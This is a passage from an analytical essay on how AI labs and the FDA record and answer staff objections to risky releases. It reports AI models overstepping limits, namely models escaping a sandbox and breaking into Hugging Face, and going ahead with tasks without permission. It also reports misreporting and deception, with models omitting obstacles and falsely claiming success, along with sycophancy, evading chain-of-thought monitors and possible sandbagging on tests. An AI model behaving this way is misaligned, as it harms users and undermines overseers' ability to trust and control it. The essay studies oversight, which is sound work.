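Woodcock replied that she had been trying to win the team over to a more flexible view, and that she had far more experience than they did with evidence on very rare diseases. She complained that the FDA's Office of New Drugs had never issued clear guidance on how large an effect is sufficient, although she had long suggested it. She also thought the reviewers had presented the evidence badly to the advisory committee and played down the views of patient advocates. Brennan (2016) reported in *Academic DMD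 Experts Criticize ‘Errors’ in FDA Ad Com Briefing Documents* that more than 35 outside experts had criticised errors in the papers the FDA prepared for the committee.

The board accepted that Woodcock had the best of intentions and that a director may shape policy and resolve disputes. It objected to the order of events. If a director announces a conclusion before her staff have finished their reviews, she can no longer be sure that their silence means agreement.

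The reviewers also faced pressure from outside the agency. Unger received 2,792 emails urging approval, and some of the correspondence to the FDA was abusive. Pink Sheet's *Eteplirsen Review Offers Lessons For FDA, Advocacy Groups, Industry* reported that reviewers believed outsiders had gone beyond patient input to intimidation. BioPharma Dive, a trade news site, recalled in 2024 that several reviewers left after the decision.

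### What a reader can trace

Somebody who thinks that Woodcock was wrong can still find out how she reached her decision. A reader can follow Unger's objection through her answer, his appeal and the board's report, or start from the approval and find the reviewers' names and which offices opposed it. The dates also show that Woodcock wrote on 14 July that she had read Unger's review, which he did not finish until 16 July. She had apparently seen a draft.

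Woodcock told the board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" and that without the approval it would not have enough money to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. Her written decision gives scientific and legal grounds but never mentions the company's finances. Her remarks attracted criticism when they came out, as the title of Pink Sheet's *Woodcock's Consideration of Sarepta Financial Issues Raises Eyebrows* suggests.

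The board learned of this argument, and of the reviewer's silence, only by interviewing people. Without Unger's appeal, the published file would probably have contained neither. Even a signed decision with detailed reasons can omit something the decision-maker considered, and a reviewer who reads only the documents is unlikely to notice.

### The confirmatory trial

The FDA required Sarepta to run a new trial, according to a report at the time by RAPS, a professional society for drug regulation. Woodcock had relied on this safeguard in her decision, writing that adequate confirmatory studies were under way or planned, and she wanted Sarepta to test higher doses. Unger doubted that the requirement would have much force. By his account, the FDA had never managed to withdraw a drug because a company had failed to confirm its benefit after accelerated approval. He predicted that eteplirsen would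 stay on sale whether or not anyone verified that it worked.

Three years later, Sarepta was behind schedule on the trial that was a condition of eteplirsen's approval. In December 2019 the FDA still approved golodirsen, another of the company's Duchenne drugs, based on the same stand-in measure. Unger objected again. Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* reported that Peter Stein of the Office of New Drugs granted Sarepta's appeal but noted that the company had not conducted the eteplirsen trial on time.

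It is unclear whether Sarepta has since completed the trial, or where the condition stands in 2026. The approval file contains the promise but not its outcome, because the file ends at the decision. Somebody has to keep adding entries until the condition is met or the approval ends if a risk acceptance is to remain traceable.

The condition also had no automatic consequence if the trial was late, so eteplirsen stayed on the market unless the FDA acted to withdraw it. An expiry date would have required Sarepta to produce results or ask for more time, but patients who believed the drug was helping them could have lost it because of the company's delay.

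### Why the public can read the file

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires the FDA to publish its file on a newly approved drug with a new active ingredient, including any disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. The FDA's appeal rules, in force since 2009, added a set procedure for taking a dispute to the commissioner and required Borio's board to give its reasons in writing, along with any minority views. The publication requirement applies to approvals, so the public would probably have learned much less about the dispute if Woodcock had sided with her reviewers.

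A private AI company can write a similar appeal route into its own rules, and could improve on the FDA's by letting an uninvolved expert decide the substance of the dispute. But it has no equivalent legal duty to publish its staff's disagreements, and it can keep most of its documents confidential. It also judges its own model, whereas the FDA was judging Sarepta's drug, so an employee who appeals against a release is appealing to people whose revenue may depend on that release.

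## OpenAI, 2025 and 2026: warnings that did not stop the work

OpenAI judges its own models, and in two known cases it went ahead after its staff had warned it. In April 2025, it released an update to ChatGPT even though some expert testers thought the update felt wrong. In 2026, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the tests continued. OpenAI published an account of the first decision, but outsiders know about the 2026 warning only because New York Times reporters saw the emails.

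### An update that "felt" slightly off

One of OpenAI's periodic updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, reached all users on Friday 25 April 2025. It made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that such behaviour raises safety concerns, such as those about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

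The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI checked its updates in four ways before launch. Offline evaluations used fixed sets of questions to measure the model's skills and personality. Safety evaluations mostly tested whether a malicious user could do harm with it, and a bad result could block a launch. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their ratings and how they used it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which the company informally called a vibe check.

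The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Four unnamed employees said these users were also more likely to come back to it every day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

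OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have checked whether this feeling was right. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. So OpenAI saw the choice as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" even though it had done well. OpenAI launched it because the trial users had responded well.

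By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday 28 April, three days after the update had reached everyone, it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call".

### A number that could not answer the objection

OpenAI concluded that it should have paid closer attention to its testers. The A/B test could hardly have shown that the testers were wrong, because it measured whether users liked the model's answers. One would expect users to like the answers whether the model was flattering them or had simply improved. The good score was therefore almost no evidence on the point in dispute, though it looked like a strong reason to overrule the testers.

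A better test would have given the old and new versions the same bad business plans and counted how often each praised them. Such a test was feasible at the time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

The general fault was that qualitative objections had no formal standing beside numerical tests. A failed safety evaluation could stop a launch, and a good A/B result counted in favour of one. A tester's remark mattered only if somebody in charge found it persuasive, and nobody seems to have been obliged to answer it or look for a measurement that would settle it. Roger Boisjoly was in a similar position the night before Challenger's launch, when NASA asked him to quantify his concern about the O-rings and he couldn't.

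In OpenAI's defence, "slightly off" is a weak objection. Testers presumably find something odd about most updates, and a company that stopped for every such remark would release very little. It is also much easier to identify the right remark in hindsight. But testers' remarks could have formal standing without amounting to a veto. The person who approves the launch could be required to write down what the testers noticed, what evidence answers it and why that evidence is good enough. Here the evidence would have been the A/B test, and somebody writing that down might have realised that the test didn't address the problem.

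OpenAI promised several changes to its launch process. It would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before every launch, and treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality flaws as reasons to block one. It would block a launch on qualitative evidence if necessary, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and publish known limitations even with minor updates.

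OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative evidence gives testers' objections much of the weight they lacked. But the company didn't specify who would decide whether to block a launch, or whether that person would have to answer the testers in writing. OpenAI also still cared a great deal about usage. In October 2025, according to four unnamed employees, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told all staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

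### What the testers said, and what OpenAI restored

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more definite warning than OpenAI does. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe checks. An unnamed member said the team had found the new version off, because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees, also unnamed, said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

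OpenAI said sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" during hands-on testing. Its account and the employees' could both be true if the team discussed the problem on Slack but nobody put it in the test results. OpenAI had some reason to make the warning sound vague, and employees who had been right had some reason to make it sound clear. A dated entry in the testers' own words would have shown how clear the warning was.

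OpenAI had also seen an earlier sign in March 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few of his deputies to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said on the record that the emails had put this new behaviour "on our radar", but a month later the launch process still had no test for it.

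After the rollback, OpenAI told users that the restored version gave "more balanced responses". But that version dated from late March, and Altman had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates, including the March one, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. That may have been a reasonable trade, but OpenAI accepted a residual risk on behalf of hundreds of millions of users and left this out of its account of the episode. In August, the company replaced the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating.

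Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporters don't tie these cases to the few days when the April update was live, so we can't tell from them how much harm OpenAI would have prevented by listening to its testers. But the cases suggest that the testers had noticed something more serious than an annoying tone.

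### The emails about monitoring

The 2026 warning was more specific and went to top executives. On 29 September 2026 The New York Times published *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman. It reported that two employees had emailed the executives because they worried that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the full report, which the Indian news site DT Next also carried, executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said that the company added no security measures.

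The reporters read the employees' emails but don't make clear whether they also read the executives' replies. The claim that nothing changed comes from the two workers, who spoke anonymously because they had no permission to discuss the matter. The article doesn't name the executives or date the emails, except to say that the employees sent them months before the models escaped from their tests. The New York Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

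Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, responded that the company was committed to safety, took security reports and concerns seriously, and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development.

OpenAI had internal channels, but that doesn't explain what happened to these two emails. An email to an executive may never be entered in a register, and then nobody has to assign it or close it. The reported reply also wasn't a risk acceptance. The executives gave the release date as their reason for wanting to continue, but apparently didn't say they had judged the risk to be small enough. If they had been required to describe the risk before accepting it, they would at least have had to find out how much monitoring there was.

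It is also unclear who had the authority to decide. Employees told the reporters that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. Nobody has reported whether Brockman or Stuckey received the emails.

Two other employees told The New York Times that workers had spent months raising concerns about testing, and that the company dismissed those concerns or acted too slowly. A later Reuters report, published by NDTV as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, cites five unnamed people who said that staff had taken security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Most of those concerns were about spies and thieves rather than badly behaved models, but three of the people said that OpenAI hadn't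 regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. OpenAI replied that it now conducts regular reviews.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, as OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. Nobody had told them to do either, and OpenAI attributed the break-ins to their attempts to complete the test.

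OpenAI had noticed warning signs well before July, apart from the two employees' emails. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone, Bloomberg) draws on a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. By 26 May, an internal team had noticed that models under test had reached the internet, which they were not supposed to do. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). Staff traced the activity to the models, but the people on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI admitted in its report that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

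The June decision is the closest to a proper risk decision of anything known about the 2026 episode, because somebody examined a particular problem and chose to continue. But on-call staff made it, and neither article gives their reasons. It is also unclear whether they knew about the emails or what the other team had seen in May. If they didn't, they were treating at least the second sign of trouble as the first. A register would have helped, because it could have linked the alert to the earlier observation and shown that the problem was still open.

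None of these reports shows that heeding the warnings would have prevented the breach. The two employees were worried about monitoring, which can reveal a problem without stopping it, and nobody has published what changes they wanted. Monitoring worked on 27 June, but people still let the test continue. The models also exploited a security flaw unknown at the time, which a careful review of the sandbox might have missed.

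OpenAI had deliberately disabled certain safeguards for the tests to measure the models' full capabilities. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Better monitoring would therefore probably have caught the models sooner, but it is much harder to know whether anybody would have acted in time, given what happened in June.

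### What left a written trace

The table covers only what outsiders can find out. OpenAI may have internal records that it hasn't published.

| Step | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Monitoring emails, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Partial. OpenAI confirmed the testers' remarks afterwards, and unnamed employees described a Slack channel. | Yes, in the emails that reporters read. There is no sign of an entry in a register. |
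| Assignment to a risk owner | No known trace. | No known trace. |
| Remediation | None known before launch. OpenAI described the rollback and its planned changes afterwards. | None after the emails, according to the two workers. OpenAI announced stronger monitoring after the breach. |
| Statement of residual risk | No known trace, either for the update or for the version that OpenAI restored. | No known trace. |
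| Acceptance or refusal | OpenAI gave its decision and reason a week after launch, but not who decided. | Executives reportedly replied that testing must continue. No judgement of the risk is known. |
| Closure | No known criteria or closing decision. | No known trace. |

OpenAI wrote its account of the GPT-4o decision after the rollback, when everyone knew the launch had gone badly, so a reader can't tell how strong the testers' remarks seemed at the time. Employees wrote the monitoring emails before the breach, so hindsight can't have influenced them, but the record stops almost immediately after them.

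Outsiders also learned about the two warnings in very different ways. ChatGPT's users saw the flattery themselves and complained at once. OpenAI responded with a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which the software developer Simon Willison called "relatively thin". Willison (2025) was delighted with the longer account that followed and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage. OpenAI disclosed the testers' doubts in that account, but the Slack channel became public only when journalists reported on it in November.

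Users could not have noticed that an internal test lacked monitoring. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July and promised a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, with two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, assessing how the models had behaved. The technical report came out in August. More than a month later, The New York Times described the employees' exchanges with executives as previously unreported. The emails might never have become public if the models had stayed in their sandbox.

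### Staff concerns in November 2026

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates.

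According to these sources, the models had become difficult or even impossible to control in some internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or produced a misleading version of it. Some staff thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

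An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security. The spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Two dozen is a lot of sources, and Anthropic's alignment lead had expressed the same general worry publicly in September, writing that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". But only the unnamed sources support the claims about how particular models behaved and how many employees object to releasing them. Mills doesn't break her sources down by company, and some of those she spoke to about the debate work at neither company. She also doesn't report whether anybody had filed a formal objection to a specific model,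 or what answer they got. Staff objections can stop a release, since OpenAI announced in September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers had raised. The Axios report doesn't show whether the objections it describes are open, accepted or closed.

Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, quickly responded to the report, saying that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Testimony would show who raised some of the concerns, but Congress would also need the companies' records to find out what happened to each concern.

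The proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies would make such records harder to start. Many of the usual checks happen shortly before a public launch, so a model that is never launched may not go through them. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and one of them was for internal use only. For such models, staff need to be able to object to further training or internal use, and someone has to answer them before that work continues.

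## GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra: how much of a release decision can be traced

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November it released the next candidate, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI publicly explained why it held back GPT-6.1 and published a system card for GPT-6.2, so outsiders can learn quite a lot about what its tests found, but it is much harder for them to find out who weighed those findings and against what standard.

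### Who decides, on paper

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework still sets the rules for such decisions, since the company does not appear to have published the revision it was preparing.

Staff first compile test results on the model's dangerous abilities. If those abilities reach a threshold, staff also describe how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguards address each route, how well they work and what risk remains. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones.

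The chief executive, or somebody he designates, then makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. That is more specific than Meta's unnamed "leadership team", but because he can delegate the decision, an outsider can't tell from the rules who accepted the risk of a particular model.

The Safety Advisory Group can't block a decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can make decisions without it. OpenAI says leadership has this power to prevent a "filibuster", which is reasonable, since advisers could otherwise stop a release by never finishing their review. But when leadership decides without the group, there is no recommendation to compare the decision with. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, but the framework doesn't require either to approve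 a release beforehand.

OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. It also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments. But it doesn't promise to disclose, inside or outside the company, that leadership rejected a recommendation or why. If the group advised against a release and the chief executive went ahead, OpenAI could keep all these promises without the public ever learning of the disagreement.

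OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law. Under its section on accepting risk, OpenAI judges residual risk by considering the scale and probability of harm and the quality of the safeguards, and adds "appropriate safety margins". If the risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model without further safeguards. The framework also sorts models into three tiers by capability for most kinds of risk. But it doesn't specify the tier or the probability of harm at which a risk becomes unacceptable, so a reader can't use it to work out what OpenAI should have decided.

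Another section, "Allocation of responsibility for risk management", assigns responsibility to companies rather than posts. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited with the European code of practice. This makes sense for a regulator, who needs to know which company to hold liable. Details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions are only in the older framework. The Irish company's board oversees these risks for European purposes, but neither framework explains what would happen if the board disagreed with the chief executive.

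The people below the chief executive have also changed. In the May document, the Head of Preparedness is among those who may propose changes to it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* later reported that the company had folded safety back into research in July, when its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, and had then broken up the preparedness team. The formal authority to accept a risk did not move, but the Safety Advisory Group depends on other people's reports, and outsiders can't tell from the May document who now writes them.

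By November 2026 OpenAI was describing the group's role more loosely. Each move to the next stage of development requires a safety review, but the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every deployment within its scope. The newer wording may only reflect that the post also covers earlier stages, such as training, where the group's review was never automatic. The post leaves open who carries out the required review at those stages.

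### A standard that OpenAI had yet to write

OpenAI distinguishes between High and Critical abilities. The company must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High, and during development as well if the model reaches Critical. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

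In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what protection such a model would need. It wrote that it would halt further development until it had specified a standard, and expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 7 August 2026 it said that Astra might have reached it, and paused internal work on the model until that work met stricter security controls. About two weeks later some training and evaluation runs met the new requirements, but a significant number of others were still on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI described further safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and said that only a group of testers would initially have access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

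OpenAI stopped a good deal of work and tightened its requirements. An outsider can't tell whether those requirements amount to the Critical standard that the framework called for, or who judged them sufficient. If they fall short of it, the company needed a waiver to keep developing the model. The same questions remain open for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI also rates Critical in cybersecurity.

The framework has one good rule about changing its requirements. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the other developer. Outsiders should therefore at least be able to find out about this kind of exception.

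### GPT-6.1 Astra: a refusal without a published threshold

In late September OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns researchers had raised during internal testing. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the newspaper's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive, because it didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also overstepped its permissions by going ahead with tasks without asking and sometimes turning to outside tools and services even if that might be unsafe.

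This is a clear improvement on the sycophantic update of 2025. Researchers raised concerns before the release, OpenAI acted on them, and a senior employee explained them on the record. But Jain's explanation doesn't show that she made the decision, which under the framework belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his designee.

Altman described the decision in milder terms. In thezvi's summary of a CNBC appearance, he treated it as a normal part of business, since the model would not have been good for users. In November OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. Both accounts can be true, but they imply different records. A company can drop a disappointing product without writing down a criterion, but if it refuses a release on safety grounds, there should be a requirement that the model missed, and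 that requirement should also apply to the next model.

It is hard to tell what that requirement was. The framework sets thresholds for abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not for deception or overstepping, which it covers indirectly. When OpenAI relies on a model's good behaviour as a safeguard, it treats deception as evidence that the safeguard is weak. Its teams are also supposed to set a threshold for how well each safeguard must work. GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore have missed a specific number, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published one. Jain's explanation compares the model only with its predecessor.

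Outsiders can look up part of that comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on deceptive interactions with users and on obeying restrictions. There is no known counterpart for GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI promises to publish results for major deployments and it never deployed this model. The FDA's duty to publish its files has the same gap. This is unfortunate, because a refusal is the best evidence of the standard a company actually applies. An approval shows only that somebody judged the model good enough, and a series of approvals would look much the same whether the standard was strict or lax.

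The decision also leaves two questions open. The price comparison in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* shows that the company did sell a smaller model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, and an outsider would want to know whether it had the same faults. OpenAI also hoped to train GPT-6.1 Astra's base model further and build later GPT-6 models from it, so the researchers' concerns should stay open in the register until somebody shows that those models no longer have the faults. It isn't clear whether GPT-6.2 Astra is one of them, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its release closed the objection to GPT-6.1 Astra.

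### GPT-6.2 Astra: what OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. It rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It also rated Astra High for AI self-improvement, and had not previously released a model with that rating to the public. A model at that level helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024.

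In the passages of the card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. Both were easier to jailbreak, that is, to trick into ignoring their safety training. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse, and thezvi considers the problem partly mitigated. Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

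The omitted obstacles closely resemble a fault that Jain had described in GPT-6.1 Astra in September. If a model is asked to repair a program and run the tests, it misleads the user by reporting success without mentioning that it couldn't run half of them. OpenAI seems to class such omissions as deception, since one part of the card has the heading "Blocker Deception". In both cases the company found the new model worse than GPT-6 Astra, but it held back one and released the other.

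There could be good reasons for accepting GPT-6.2 Astra's regression but not GPT-6.1 Astra's. GPT-6.2 Astra may have got only slightly worse, or its omissions may have been less serious than GPT-6.1 Astra's false accounts. GPT-6.1 Astra also overstepped its permissions, which may have mattered more. But if the rule was that a new model must be no more deceptive than the last one, GPT-6.2 Astra apparently broke it on at least one measure. If the rule was a fixed limit, an outsider needs to know the limit and both models' results. A short entry explaining why the two decisions differed would be more useful to readers than more benchmark scores.

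It's also hard to know how much to trust the tests behind the risk levels, because the outside biology experts disagreed. By thezvi's account of the card, Sequitur Research found large improvements over GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. His best guess is that the model sensed it was being tested and held back. The results may differ only because the tests did, but the model's greater awareness of tests makes his worry reasonable. Under OpenAI's framework, staff should respond to this problem by finding a testing method that overcomes such behaviour or else assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's abilities. The decision record should show which of these OpenAI did, and how the Safety Advisory Group weighed the experts' conflicting findings.

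The evasion of monitors raises a similar question. The Frontier Governance Framework's middle tier for loss of control covers models that can reliably escape detection, including by monitors that read their reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra may well fall below that tier, because evading monitors better in some tests is weaker evidence than evading them reliably. OpenAI also describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. Still, anyone who accepted the risk should have said how close the model came to the tier, because this kind of monitoring is one of OpenAI's safeguards.

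OpenAI planned to offer a version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small group it had separately approved. It kept monitoring these users and blocking the riskiest kinds of help. It also expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, tightened containment during internal training and testing, and began preparing for a model that reaches Critical in biology. Thezvi credited the company with admitting the self-improvement rating but doubted that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough "if it mattered most".

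The card has a change log, which is valuable because people cite system cards for months after a release. Thezvi noticed that OpenAI had edited its wording about AI self-improvement on launch day. In his paraphrase, OpenAI first wrote that something was coming, then that it might someday happen, a difference he thought was minor. To know what the company believed when it approved the model, a reader would need both versions and the reason for the change.

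OpenAI does not name anyone in these quoted passages as having accepted the remaining risk. It writes that "we determined" the risk levels and that "we" applied the safeguards. Even a complete account of the evidence would not fill this gap, because classifying a model as Critical is a separate decision from accepting the risk that remains after the safeguards. The framework gives one person the decision to accept that risk, and the public has no known way to find out who that was for GPT-6.2 Astra.

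### One finding, from report to retest

The best-documented part of the GPT-6.2 decision is an outside evaluation by SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks. SecureBio examined the model before release and published a summary, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), on 2 December. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

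SecureBio received access on 26 October. OpenAI supplied several versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. In the versions with full production safeguards, separate programs called classifiers blocked dangerous requests. One version had its biology classifiers switched off so that testers could see whether the model itself would refuse. Another had no biological safeguards, so testers could measure what the model could do.

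One test measured whether the model would help someone evade the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders to catch dangerous sequences. With the classifiers off, the new model refused 2.1% of these requests, while earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and continued helping. That offers some protection, but a user could apply the same advice to the dangerous sequence.

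The versions with full safeguards refused every request, so an ordinary user would have been blocked. SecureBio was concerned that people may find ways past the classifiers, and that OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers. In either case, the model's own refusals would be the main protection left. Those refusals matter because the model still had the ability. The version without safeguards scored 69.8% on the same test, only slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

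SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October. On 6 November it received updated launch candidates. With the classifiers off, the updated model refused 100% of the requests. SecureBio sent its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

This is most of a decision record. It shows what the testers found, when they told OpenAI, and that the same test gave a much better result when repeated. OpenAI also received the finding early enough to change the model. SecureBio doesn't say it asked OpenAI to delay the release, so the finding may not have been a full objection, but a company would need to handle an objection the same way.

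The missing parts of the record are on OpenAI's side. There is no known account of who was responsible for the fix or what they changed. This matters because a model trained or instructed to refuse requests that closely resembled SecureBio's could score 100% on the repeated test and still help with a differently worded request. It is also unclear who decided that 100% on this test was enough to close the matter, or whether anyone had set that target beforehand. A reader would also want a version number linking the model SecureBio retested to the one OpenAI released.

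OpenAI had published more of its own side in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. It had asked outside experts, including METR, to review how it tested the risk of someone retraining the models to cause harm. The model card listed which of the experts' recommendations OpenAI had adopted and which it had not, with reasons, and METR published its own account of the review. The rejected recommendations are the most useful part of such a list, because readers can see where the company and its reviewers disagreed and judge who had the better argument. The experts advised on OpenAI's methods, not on whether to release the models, and the list doesn't replace a signed acceptance of the risk. But a similar entry for SecureBio's finding would need only a few lines.

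### Who can stop a research run

Both Astra decisions concern releases. After the Hugging Face breach, it also matters who can approve or stop a training run or an internal test.

In September OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases covering frontier training. According to thezvi's summary, the training needs approval from senior leaders, listed as the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist. The guidelines also allow for dissent through "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. Thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff to the approvers, so that the power to object isn't concentrated at one level of management. He has a point, since a research lead who wants the run to go ahead is a poor check on it, and the other two may also be under pressure to keep research moving.

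OpenAI also requires research jobs that use agents to be tied to an approved safety case. An investigator who found an agent misbehaving could trace the job to its safety case, and from there to the people who approved it and the risks they knew about. This would also work for a model the company never intended to release. But if staff can attach a new job to a broad approval from months earlier, the job will have a valid reference even though nobody has considered its particular risks.

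In August, OpenAI tightened its rules for handling problems that arise during an approved run. Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has broken through a critical security boundary, it goes to the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show that it's a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. Help Net Security reports that the rule covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models at or above the level of OpenAI's Sol model use tools.

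The rule rightly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, so doubt is a reason to stop. That was not the case on the night before Challenger's launch. The rule might have changed the outcome in June, when OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue.

A real case soon arose under the rule. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and reached the live internet. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. That is far better than in July. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring, the system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

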